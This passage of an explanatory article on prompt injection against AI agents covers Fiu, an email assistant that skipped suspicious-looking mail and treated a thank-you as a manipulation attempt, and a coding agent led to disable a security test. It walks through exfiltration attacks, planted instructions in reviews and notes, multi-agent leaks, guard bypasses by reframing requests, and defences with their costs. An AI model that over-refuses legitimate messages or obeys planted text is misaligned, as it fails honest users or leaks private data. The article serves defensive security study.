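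Private data can be exfiltrated without using the public internet. ChatGPT runs code in an isolated container without direct internet access. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes how Check Point Research found a way to pass data between containers belonging to different accounts. The containers all got software packages from the same internal service, which let them attach notes to the packages and read notes left by other containers.

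An attacker could leave instructions in a note, then send the victim a prompt or shared conversation that told the agent to read it. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT answered the victim's question normally while it retrieved email from the victim's connected Gmail account and left it in the service that held the note, for the attacker to collect. This attack required more from the victim than EchoLeak did, because the victim had to use the attacker's prompt or conversation. OpenAI has closed this path, but Check Point warns that other AI platforms may have a similar design.

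## Defences and what they cost legitimate users

Microsoft, Salesforce and OpenAI closed the routes researchers had used to take data out of their products, but developers also want protection against attacks nobody has reported yet. They can add it through the prompt, the model's training, filters around the model, and the ordinary software that carries out the model's tool calls.

| Where the defence acts | Example at Larkfield | Goals it helps against | How it fails |
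|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | A sentence forbidding the assistant to discuss its instructions | All four, weakly | The attacker's text competes with it in the same context |
| Training | A model that ranks the shop's rules above a customer's requests | All four, if the attack conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction | Attacks unlike the training examples, or text in the wrong role |
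| Input and output filters | A program that blocks replies containing TENT-4417 | Mainly prompt extraction, forbidden content and secrets | Rewording gets past them, and harmless requests set them off |
| Ordinary software | A server that checks who may issue refunds | Hidden tools and secrets | Permissions are wrong, or an attacker misuses a permitted action |

Ordinary software does little to prevent the lighthouse sonnet, because the reply itself breaks the rule and a permission check can't distinguish a poem from a delivery update. It also can't stop the model from reciting its system prompt, although it can make the prompt less valuable to an attacker. Developers rely mainly on the other three layers to prevent both.

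### Teaching the model to rank instructions

Prompt instructions take minutes to write. Two common techniques against indirect injection are spotlighting, which marks the untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after it. Neither guarantees that the model will ignore instructions in the untrusted text. In the Nevan audit, 296 models revealed the flag despite a direct instruction to protect it.

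Training tries to make the right choice habitual. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), in which Wallace and colleagues proposed the ranking, compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program, including a stranger's, with full privileges. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that obey the i-th message, counting down from the highest rank. Then

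Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

At Larkfield, this excludes the lighthouse sonnet but allows one about tents. Taken literally, it also lets Otto's planted review add a recommendation for his spray, because the recommendation conflicts with neither the shop's instructions nor the customer's question, so a model needs more than a ranking to resist the attack.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that a short program could grade, such as always including a certain word. A second model attacked the current version of GPT-5-Mini and used the results to revise its message, so the attacks adapted as training progressed. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, which kept the model from earning rewards by refusing everything.

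The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the model, with bounties for success.

| System | Average attempts per task | Tasks in which the attacker succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After hierarchy training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with an output monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The training also helped with content restrictions. When the system prompt contained a safety policy, the training reduced unsafe replies from 6.6% to 0.7%. It also raised resistance to attacks from the Tensor Trust game from 86% to 94%. Resistance to an older set of Gandalf attacks was 99% with or without the training.

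Scores on science and mathematics questions hardly changed. But graders preferred the model's answers to those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time instead of 71%, and a score for response style also fell. When Guo and colleagues left out the harmless lookalikes, robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness on sensitive questions fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

The trained model got a perfect score on OpenAI's fixed test of indirect injection, up from 44%, but that is weak evidence of how it would handle an attacker who can adapt. When the researchers trained another model to attack it, the attacker's success rate rose throughout training, though more slowly when the monitor was on. Hierarchy training also relies on software to label text correctly. As *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out, text that gets a privileged label gains influence over the model, whoever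 wrote it.

### Gandalf and the price of a false alarm

The Gandalf game tests prompt instructions and filters by having players try to extract a password from a chatbot, as in the SaTML competition. Lakera opened the game in May 2023, and more than a million people had played it by 2025. For *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025), Lakera's researchers ran a special version from October 1 to November 7, 2024, and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. The game randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models, all now obsolete, and one of three applications: a general chatbot, a summariser or a chatbot that discussed only wizards.

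Level A had no defence, and level B added a short instruction. Players then faced three harder levels, C1, C2 and C3, in random order. C1 added a word filter to level B, and C2 added a second model that checked each exchange. C3 instead used a long prompt that described likely tricks. Level D combined all three.

Pfister and colleagues analysed the results with the Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model (D-SEC), which measures attackers and ordinary users separately and counts whole sessions instead of single messages.

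- **Attacker failure rate (AFR):** the share of attacker sessions that end without a successful attack.
- **Session completion rate (SCR):** the share of ordinary users' sessions in which the defence blocks nothing.

The value of a defence to the developer is

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR,

where Q measures security, here by AFR, and R measures usefulness, here by SCR. The developer chooses λ, between 0 and 1, as the weight to put on usefulness.

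The table gives the results for GPT-4 as a general chatbot. The ordinary questions came from a public collection of 1,000 chatbot prompts. For the borderline ones, the researchers wrote roughly 60 harmless questions meant to set off the defences, such as how to protect a password.

| Level | Defence | Attacker failure rate | Ordinary questions blocked | Borderline questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
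| B | Short instruction | 20% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| C1 | Short instruction and word filter | 43% | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| C2 | Short instruction and second model | 39% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| C3 | Long prompt | 93% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| D | All combined | 78% | 1.9% | 26.3% |

Level D looks weaker than C3 only because the players who reached it had already beaten every other level. The long prompt's good result doesn't show that prompts work better than filters in general, since the researchers put more work into that prompt than into the second model. The word filter blocked any message containing "password" or "secret", so it had trouble with borderline questions.

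A developer who runs all three C defences on every message can block a message if any defence flags it (a strict rule) or only if all three do (a lenient rule). Pfister and colleagues tested both rules on single messages, using the last prompts from players' sessions and the borderline questions. The strict rule blocked 87% of attacks and let 62% of harmless questions through. The lenient rule blocked 15% of attacks and let 99% of harmless questions through.

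| Weight on usefulness | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.25 | 0.75 × 0.87 + 0.25 × 0.62 = **0.81** | 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.99 = 0.36 |
| λ = 0.75 | 0.25 × 0.87 + 0.75 × 0.62 = 0.68 | 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.99 = **0.78** |

The two rules are equally good at λ ≈ 0.66. A shop might choose a value well below that to guard its refunds, or a higher one to enforce a topic rule. Of the 256 possible rules for combining three yes-or-no verdicts, the best scored 0.85 at λ = 0.75, better than either rule here.

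The choice of test questions matters as much as λ. Level D let through about 95% of ordinary questions, averaged across the three models. At that rate, the strict rule would score 0.93 at λ = 0.75, and the lenient rule could score at most 0.79. A developer who tests only on tricky questions may reject a filter that most customers would never notice.

Pfister and colleagues also drew four conclusions about designing defences.

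Narrow applications were harder to attack. With GPT-4, players beat an average of 1.73 levels of the general chatbot, 1.37 of the wizard chatbot and 1.28 of the summariser. The benefit of a narrow scope was clearest when defences were weak. With GPT-4o-mini and only the basic instructions of level B, attackers failed in 38% of sessions with the general chatbot and 81% with the summariser. Results were mixed at level D, which few players reached.

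Layering defences helped because each one caught some attacks that the others missed. All three C defences blocked the same attack only 14.5% of the time. But a legitimate user's message also has to get past every layer.

A defence can also block a whole session after several warnings, so that an attacker's failed attempts count against them. Pfister and colleagues looked at sessions whose final attack got past every defence and counted how often earlier messages had triggered the combined defence. Blocking at the third warning would have stopped 75% of these sessions. Ordinary users' risk of being locked out depends on what they ask. If each message independently has a 1.9% chance of a false alarm, the rate for GPT-4 on ordinary questions, fewer than 1% of users who send 20 messages will be locked out. At the 26.3% rate for borderline questions, about 93% will. An attacker may also be able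 to start again after being blocked, as with message limits.

Finally, a system prompt can make answers worse without causing refusals. The long prompt blocked almost no ordinary questions on GPT-4, but the typical reply was about 15% shorter than with no defence. A developer who counted only refusals would have missed this change. The researchers didn't grade the replies' quality, so the shorter ones may be just as good. The password, a common word such as "impeccable", also appeared in 5.0% of GPT-4's replies to harmless questions under the long prompt, compared with 1.8% with no defence.

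### Defences against attackers who adapt

Gandalf's players could adjust to each defence, but researchers often test a new defence on a fixed list of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each one. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
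|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a hidden test | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
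| Checks that rely on a hidden test | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

The old and new results sometimes differed greatly. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, had succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% against spotlighting and sandwiching.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of cases that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one participant succeeded in every case. This comparison favours the humans because only one of them had to succeed in each case.

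Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attackers plenty of computing power and, when testing filters, access to the detector's confidence scores. Their results therefore show that the defences can fail, but not how often an ordinary criminal would beat them. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

For evaluation, they conclude that a low attack success rate on a fixed test is weak evidence of security, and that surviving an automated attack is necessary but not enough. Testers should know how the defence works and try to break it by hand. They should also check apparent successes themselves, because an attacker can fool the model that grades the results. Even a thorough test can't prove that nobody will break the defence.

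Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a much weaker attacker in *AutoDojo*. It didn't know which defence it faced, saw only whether each attack worked, and had six rounds to revise its attacks. Against GPT-4o-mini protected by PIGuard, attack success rose from 0% with fixed attacks to 28.0%. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same filter, it rose only to 4.6%. Filters can therefore hold off a limited attacker fairly well. However, PIGuard and Protect AI's filter also removed harmless material that agents needed, which cut the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half.

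The user's request made a large difference too. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user spelled out the whole task, and 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. If Ines asks Larkfield's assistant to "deal with today's emails", Otto's request for a refund can look like any other email the assistant was asked to handle.

### Limiting what a manipulated model can do

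Some developers assume that an attacker will eventually manipulate the model, so they design the system to limit the damage. The simplest approach is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the data, tools and credentials that its job requires.

OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends tying permissions to the current task as well. In its example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. Even if the company allows payments of that size to that vendor, the agent should need separate approval, because a renewal is a new contract that nobody asked it to sign. The guide also calls instructions alone "a weak defense". If a coding agent follows text in a code repository and tries to turn off a security test, the repository's own rules should block the change.

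Confirmation works best when it is rare and specific. Ines can sensibly approve an €85 refund if the screen shows the order, the amount and the courier's record. If she also has to approve every search, she will probably stop reading the requests. As OpenAI notes, approval before sending doesn't undo an earlier reading of a sensitive record or stop the data from leaving by another permitted route.

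Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns these ideas into a test. Without human approval or another reliable check, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but property C covers any change the agent can make, so the rule applies to refunds as well as leaks. Larkfield's staff assistant has all three properties because it reads strangers' emails, can see customers' records and can issue refunds. The shop could restrict it to messages from staff, take away its access to records and refunds, or have Ines approve each refund and outgoing message.

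An agent may also change configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with web browsing and no private data, then permanently loses outside communication before it opens internal systems. The planted text may still be in the context, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

The rule limits the worst outcomes but doesn't make injection less likely. Meta says it doesn't cover lesser harms such as misinformation, so Otto could still get his spray recommended. It can also fail if a user approves a request without reading it, and it is awkward for agents that work in the background with nobody there to approve requests.

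### CaMeL's separation of plans from data

CaMeL, a 2025 design, goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose Ines asks for a summary of today's complaints about late parcels to be sent to the warehouse manager.

1. A privileged model reads only Ines's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that searches the emails, has them summarised and sends the summary to the manager.
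2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary.
3. Separate software runs the program. It tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the shop's policies before every tool call.

Otto's email can mislead the quarantined model, but it can't add a step that sends him addresses, because the program was written before any model read his email. CaMeL makes the program's sequence of steps, called its control flow, depend only on trusted text.

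Under CaMeL, untrusted data can still decide which of the program's existing branches runs. It can also supply values, such as the address for a reply, so the shop needs a policy on who may receive private data. Otto can also still fill the summary with lies.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap when several agents work together. They built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work and the third sent messages. The coordinating agent pasted a summary of the database into its instructions, so text planted in the database got the messaging agent to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The system had treated untrusted data as a trusted request. The same could happen with Otto's review when one Larkfield agent summarises it for another. The researchers fixed this by passing such data between agents in a separate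 channel that the privileged models can't read.

A further test ran five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and never with the fix. But the attacks were predetermined, and none worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the test couldn't show a security benefit for that model.

### What the limits cost

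*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarised task performance under CaMeL as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, but tests in 2026 found larger losses in performance. The table includes three other defences that restrict an agent's actions. Progent limits tool calls to a policy based on the user's request. DRIFT plans the permitted calls and adds a model that looks for conflicting instructions. ROPE checks whether sensitive values, such as a payee, came from the user.

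| Defence | Kind of task | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Industrial tasks shared among agents | −21.6 points on average; −13.4 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 |
| DRIFT | AgentDojo | −18 points on GPT-4o-mini; −25 on Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Progent and ROPE | AgentDojo | At most −7 points |
| Progent, adapted | Shell commands | −64% to −75% of the original rate on three of four models |

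The CaMeL figures come from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who found that the extra protection between agents lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average, but by only 0.85 for the two strongest models. The AgentDojo figures come from Ma and colleagues, some of whom also designed ROPE. They found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but that it also reduced performance on ordinary tasks the most on four of five models.

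The last row comes from *INFUSE* (2026), which tested agents that run free-form shell commands. Progent normally checks structured tool calls with named inputs. A shell command can do almost anything, so a list of permitted commands strict enough to be safe will also block a lot of useful work. A CaMeL-style control in the same tests interfered less with legitimate work but barely changed the attack success rate. *INFUSE* limits both conclusions to its own adaptations of these defences, but developers of coding agents would face the same difficulty.

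CaMeL makes some legitimate tasks harder for a different reason. Its privileged model has to write a program to handle a tool's output before seeing that output, so it needs a full description of the format in advance. CaMeL also works poorly when the user can't specify the task. The model can write a fixed plan for "pay this bill", but not for "do everything on my to-do list", because the tasks are in the untrusted document.

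These defences also use more computing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that five attempts at each of 17 computer-use tasks cost a total of $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with Fides, another defence of this kind.

### Better training or firmer limits

Training can help defend against all four attack goals, including getting the model to write a forbidden poem or recite its system prompt, and the user doesn't have to plan the task in advance. The measured loss to users is small, at five points of preference against o1 for GPT-5-Mini. Resistance has also improved quickly, and fixed attacks now rarely work on the newest models. If that continues, a company using CaMeL may be accepting a 13-point loss for protection its model hardly needs.

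The case for architectural limits is that training gives no guarantee. Paid testers still beat the trained GPT-5-Mini, which also had a monitor, in 7.1% of tasks, and nobody can predict which inputs will work. Adaptive attackers beat all three trained defences in Nasr and colleagues' study. But a server that blocks Mara's refund will block it however she phrases the request. Several of Nasr's co-authors also helped design CaMeL, so they have a stake in this argument, but the failures they found don't depend on the argument.

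Architectural limits can also fail. CaMeL's guarantee broke when agents passed text to each other, and GitHub's lockdown mode had a bug in its permission check. Developers can at least find the cause of such a failure and fix it for everyone. When a trained model fails, its developer can retrain it on the attack but can't be sure that it will resist a reworded version.

Software limits seem the better defence for refunds, credentials and private records, because one successful attack can do lasting harm and an attacker can keep trying. Based on their audit, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues similarly advise developers to enforce critical behaviour outside the model and never to let a model acting as judge make a consequential decision alone. For topic rules and tone, training and a light filter are usually enough, since a failure does little harm and strict filters annoy customers.

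The hard cases are tasks where the user wants the agent to act on what strangers write. When Ines asks the assistant to deal with the day's emails, some customers are owed refunds, and their requests look much like Otto's. A plan fixed in advance can't list these refunds, and ranking instructions doesn't help the assistant identify the honest requests. Larkfield can check the requests against the courier's record and have Ines approve any that the record doesn't settle, but then she does part of the work she wanted the assistant to do.

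## What a solved or unsolved challenge shows about a deployed system

Larkfield could test these defences before relying on them. It would set up a copy of its assistant, replace TENT-4417 with a made-up code, and offer a prize to anyone who extracts it. If somebody submits the code, the shop knows the assistant can leak it with that model, prompt and tools, but if nobody does, the shop knows only that these people failed with the methods they tried.

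An apparent capture needs checking. *Solving the “Breaking the Prompt” DEF CON AI CTF* (Ben Simon, 2026) describes a five-stage game in which the application announced that the player had the code, regardless of what the model had replied. Players could verify a code only by entering it to unlock the next stage. Even after a genuine capture, the shop would have to guess how often the attack works and whether it would still work after the next model update.

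### Success per message and per player

What a solved or unsolved challenge shows depends heavily on how many attempts an attacker gets. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a free site where players attack AI systems. Across 30 language-model challenges, 1.97% of messages succeeded, but players eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they took on.

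Players who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of their challenges, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Some of this gap probably reflects persistence, because the researchers labelled any session of ten or fewer messages as manual, which would include many people who gave up early. Players who write scripts may also be better attackers to begin with.

### HackMyClaw

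In the best-known unsolved challenge of 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval published the email address of his AI assistant, Fiu, and challenged anyone to make it reveal a file of credentials called secrets.env. He had built Fiu on OpenClaw, an AI agent that people host themselves, and it ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Fiu could read the file, and its only defence was about 15 lines of instructions.

Irarrázaval's *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026) reports 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders after three days. Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (2026) reports that, by the end, about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts without causing a leak. The experiment cost $500 in model use, and Google temporarily suspended Fiu's email account because of the traffic.

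A standard calculation shows how much 6,000 failures could prove at best. Suppose every email had the same independent chance p of success. The chance of seeing no successes is then (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when

p ≈ 3 / 6,000 = 0.05%.

Statisticians call this the rule of three because −ln 0.05 is about 3. With 95% confidence, the success rate per email would be below one in 2,000.

A 0.05% success rate is low but not negligible, since an attacker who sent 1,000 emails would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. On Crucible's hardest challenge, 0.03% of messages succeeded. A challenge with that rate would have about a one-in-six chance of remaining unsolved after 6,000 independent attempts.

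However, the emails to Fiu weren't independent. Fiu checked its inbox every hour at first and later every three hours, so it read many attacks together, and 20 crude ones could give away a subtle one in the same batch. It also kept notes between emails, and around the 500th it wrote that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise". After a few hundred attacks it began skipping emails that looked like injections, which then hardly counted as trials, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times.

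Attackers also learned almost nothing from their failures. hackmyclaw's *Get Your Claws On The Secrets* (2026), the challenge's rules page, explains that Fiu had instructions not to reply without its owner's approval, and that a failed attack would get no answer. Most people therefore sent isolated attempts. One participant sent 20 variations within four minutes, but Irarrázaval thinks an attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous.

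Variations on one idea also tend to fail together. If the 6,000 emails contained only 300 different ideas, and each idea either works or doesn't, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 / 300, or 1%, on the share of ideas that would work. Nobody has counted the ideas, so 0.05% is better read as the answer to an idealised problem than as an estimate of Fiu's security.

In the Nevan audit, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues captured a flag from the same model, Opus 4.6, in direct chat. The results are compatible because the audit's attacker saw every reply and could adjust, and the flag was already in the model's context. Fiu, by contrast, would have had to open a file and then send its contents to a stranger.

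HackMyClaw's rules allowed attacks only by email, but other routes into OpenClaw agents have worked. In June 2026, The Hacker News reported that the security company Imperva had got an agent to carry out instructions hidden in shared contacts and location pins. According to tl;dr sec, an OpenClaw agent leaked mock cloud-service keys and customer data in phishing tests by another company, Varonis.

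Irarrázaval concluded that simple instructions had been enough, but also suggests that the choice of Opus 4.6 is probably why nobody succeeded. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because no version of Fiu ran without the instructions or on a weaker model. Willison sees the result as a sign that developers' training against injection is working, but still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage. That seems right, because the challenge is fair evidence that casual, one-shot attacks on a strong model usually fail, but little evidence of how a patient attacker would do.

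### What changes in deployment

| Condition | Typical password game | HackMyClaw | Larkfield's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts allowed | Often unlimited | Several per person, with a ban on mass mailing | As many as the attacker's accounts allow |
| Feedback | A reply to every message, sometimes a score | None unless the attack works | A reply in the chat, but often nothing after planting a review |
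| Knowledge of the target | Players know there is a secret | Players knew the file's name, the model and the gist of its instructions | The attacker has to discover the tools and data |
| Value of the secret | Points or a prize | Up to $1,000, paid once | Discounts, refunds or customers' addresses, possibly many times |
| Legitimate work to preserve | Usually little | Almost none, since nearly every email was an attack | Honest customers need answers |

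These differences can make a challenge overstate or understate the risk to a deployed system. Players usually know more about the target than a stranger would, so a solved challenge can exaggerate the danger to a real shop. But a criminal who could empty customers' accounts has reason to spend more than a weekend on the attack, and an unsolved challenge doesn't show that the shop would withstand that effort.

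The last row is the easiest to overlook. An assistant that treats every email as hostile would pass a challenge like HackMyClaw but be useless at work. Fiu showed some of this suspicion. When somebody emailed to congratulate it on its success on Hacker News, it replied that the message might be an attempt to build rapport before asking for secrets. A customer who thanks Larkfield for a quick delivery shouldn't get that answer. To test for this problem, the organiser would have to mix ordinary emails with the attacks and count how many of the ordinary ones the agent handled properly.

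### Who solved the HackerOne challenges

A contest's solve rates depend on which participants are counted. In September 2025, the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran a ten-day competition with 11 challenges. Bozdemir and colleagues report that 504 people registered and 217 were active. Completion fell from about 98% on the introductory challenge to 34% on the last.

Those percentages count only active players, meaning those who solved at least one challenge, so the 98% excludes anyone who tried the first challenge, failed and left. Of everyone who registered, 42.3% solved the first challenge and 14.7% solved the last. Of the 170 who opened the last challenge, 74 (44%) solved it.

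Bozdemir and colleagues interpret the steep fall as evidence that layered defences still frustrate skilled attackers. But a company would have reason to worry about the 74 players who solved the last challenge in ten days by getting past rules about who could see private performance reviews. Among players who solved at least ten challenges in total, 59% solved the last one.

The difference in solve rates between kinds of challenge is also not very reliable. On average, players solved 82.5% of output-manipulation challenges, such as getting a model to raise a support ticket's priority, and 74.6% of data-extraction challenges. But there were only two output-manipulation challenges, and the nine data-extraction challenges included the difficult finale. Without the finale, the data-extraction average would be about 80%, and most of the gap would disappear.

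Bozdemir and colleagues also caution that an intended solution doesn't always work, because of the models' randomness, and that players find solutions the designers didn't intend. Some solved the last challenge without using the stored-review feature, as the designers had expected them to. The organisers accepted these solutions because they graded the outcome. Grading the outcome is right for a security test, since an attacker needn't follow the designer's route, but it means that a solve doesn't prove a player has learned a particular technique.

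### AI agents as players

A captured flag may now be weak evidence of the submitter's own skill. Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025), in *AIRTBench*, had AI agents attack 70 AI-security challenges from Crucible, usually with ten runs at each. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, solved 43 challenges (61%) and succeeded in 46.9% of its runs. The leading models had an average success rate of 49% on prompt injection.

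By June 2026, an agent from the security company Adversa AI had cleared all five stages of the game with the misleading banner. Standard jailbreak phrases failed, but requests that presented the disclosure as formatting or routine paperwork worked, especially when they used the guard's own vocabulary. Adversa AI also reports that its agent cleared all five levels of a GitHub training game about tool-using assistants. Adversa AI's *We built an AI agent that breaks AI defenses* describes wins at all eight levels of a Gandalf game for agents, the first six with a single message each.

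These are a vendor's reports on its own product, and its logs lack the winning step of one stage in the five-stage game. Ben Simon cautions that the run doesn't demonstrate a general bypass of commercial defences, because nobody outside the organisers knew which models or filters were behind the guards and the run didn't measure success rates.

More evidence comes from conventional hacking contests, which test different skills but have the same problem. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran autonomous agents on 17 new challenges during a live university event. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, at a cost of $96.32 in model time. Because the challenges were new, it couldn't have found the solutions in its training data. Teams that worked with an AI assistant often held themselves back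 with vague prompts, and most scored lower than the best autonomous agents.

In the NeuroGrid contest of November 2025, 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams competed on the same 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that the AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human-only rate overall, and at 1.69 times the human-only rate among the top 5%. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. Teams chose whether to compete with AI, so differences in skill may explain part of the gap in solve rates.

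Newer models have probably overtaken that result. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) report in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* that the top team at the Insomni'hack contest in the 2025–26 season used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. One of the other three, which the organisers distributed physically, was about eight gigabytes, too large for the AI tools to process. Another was a game on a physical console, and the third required players to persuade the organisers in person. Doroshenko (2026) reports in *AI Benchmark Digest* that GPT-5.5 solved 96.3% of OpenAI's own set of professional CTF challenges within 12 attempts.

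### Training, hiring and benchmarks

How an AI assistant affects learning depends on what the learner asks it to do. Macaulay and colleagues describe an occasional player who was stuck on a challenge that restricted which characters an attack could contain. An assistant identified the type of problem and suggested a suitable encoding, and the player kept working. In another challenge, an assistant confidently reconstructed a ship's route but got it wrong, and the player learned most from checking the coordinates by hand.

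A learner who only wants the flag can skip that work. One player told Macaulay and colleagues that he had meant to learn cryptography but stopped seeing the need once a model could do it all. At an event for younger entrants, organisers supplied a model that could explain ideas but couldn't solve challenges. Many teams tried to make it solve them anyway, failed, and gave up instead of working on the problem themselves. Macaulay and colleagues interviewed only three people, so their study can't show how common either reaction is.

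Kabir, who played for a leading international team, argues that open contests have lost their value for beginners because the scoreboard no longer shows them their own progress (*The CTF scene is dead*, 2026). Beginners now compete with automated teams and feel pressure to use AI before they understand what it is doing, so he recommends practice sites without that pressure. His objection applies less to games that stay open as lessons. CrowdStrike, for example, ran a $100,000 agent-manipulation contest in September 2026 and planned to keep the game online for teaching (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). A player can still learn why an injected instruction works, even if an agent could finish the game faster.

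For employers, a high rank in an unsupervised contest is hard to interpret because it might reflect skill, good automation or a large budget for model time. Macaulay and colleagues cite a report of one team spending about $8,000 on AI at a single event. Organisers can lock down the computers at in-person finals, but this doesn't help with the online qualifiers that decide who gets there. They can also rank people playing without AI separately, though one contest offered no prizes in its human-only ranking, which left little reason to enter it honestly.

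RitzSec, an online contest that allowed limited AI use, required teams competing for prizes to explain their solutions in writing, and its organisers interviewed the top teams about the hardest challenges. They treated suspiciously fast solves only as a reason to look closer. They banned about 100 teams. An employer can similarly ask a candidate to explain a solution, then change one condition of the challenge.

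Banning AI from a test makes little sense if the job involves supervising AI. According to Help Net Security's *Hack The Box helps enterprises evaluate AI agents for cybersecurity roles* (2026), Hack The Box now scores security staff on whether they question an agent's work and step in when necessary, and it sells repeated tests of companies' own agents in defined roles. Those tests are closer to the job than an old scoreboard, but the claims about their merits come from the company that sells them.

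Once every strong model solves nearly all of a fixed set of challenges, the set can no longer rank those models, though it can still show when a model has become worse. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes jeopardy-style contests as a solved game for well-built agents and proposes attack-and-defence contests instead. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that governments and companies therefore need new tests to predict what a model can do.

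That argument concerns models as attackers. When the model is the target, a capable AI attacker makes the test more useful because it can try thousands of variations in fresh sessions and rerun them after every update. A flag that nobody captured in a human-only contest is also less reassuring, since real attackers can use AI tools too.

### When a challenge is worth running

CTFs are useful mainly because they are cheap to run and their results are easy to verify. Fiu's organiser got 6,000 attacks for about $500 and a small prize. A planted flag leaves little room to dispute whether data leaked, whereas a judge's score for a harmful answer is easier to dispute. People also invent attacks that no fixed list contains, which is why the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, calls competitions a unique way to assess security under adversarial pressure. Findings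 from CTFs can also apply to deployed systems, as when some Tensor Trust attacks worked on commercial chatbots.

But a flag is a poor measure of harm. A leaked test string counts the same as a leaked customer database, and the honest customers a defence turns away don't count at all. Challenges also leave out much of what makes professional security work difficult. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) argues that CTF puzzles suit language models especially well, and that in real assessments the models still need guidance from experienced practitioners. Include Security has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells such assessments, but the difference is real, because a tester at Larkfield may have to decide whether an odd refund is a flaw at all, while a CTF player knows there is one to find.

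The objections are strongest against treating an unsolved challenge as proof that a system is safe. They matter much less when a solved challenge is used to refute a claim. If Larkfield believes that its prompt protects the discount code, one verified capture is enough to show that it doesn't, and the shop can move the code to the server without knowing the exact success rate.

To learn more than that, Larkfield should attack the whole application, including its filters and tools, and start each attempt in a fresh session. Attackers should see the same replies that real customers would see. The shop should mix in genuine questions and report how many the application answered correctly, along with the number of successful attacks per attempt and per attacker. Zero leaks in 6,000 such attempts would support an upper limit of one leak per 2,000 attempts, but only for attackers like the ones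 tested.

The refund tool needs fewer trials. Because the server's permission check ignores wording, the shop can test each type of account directly.
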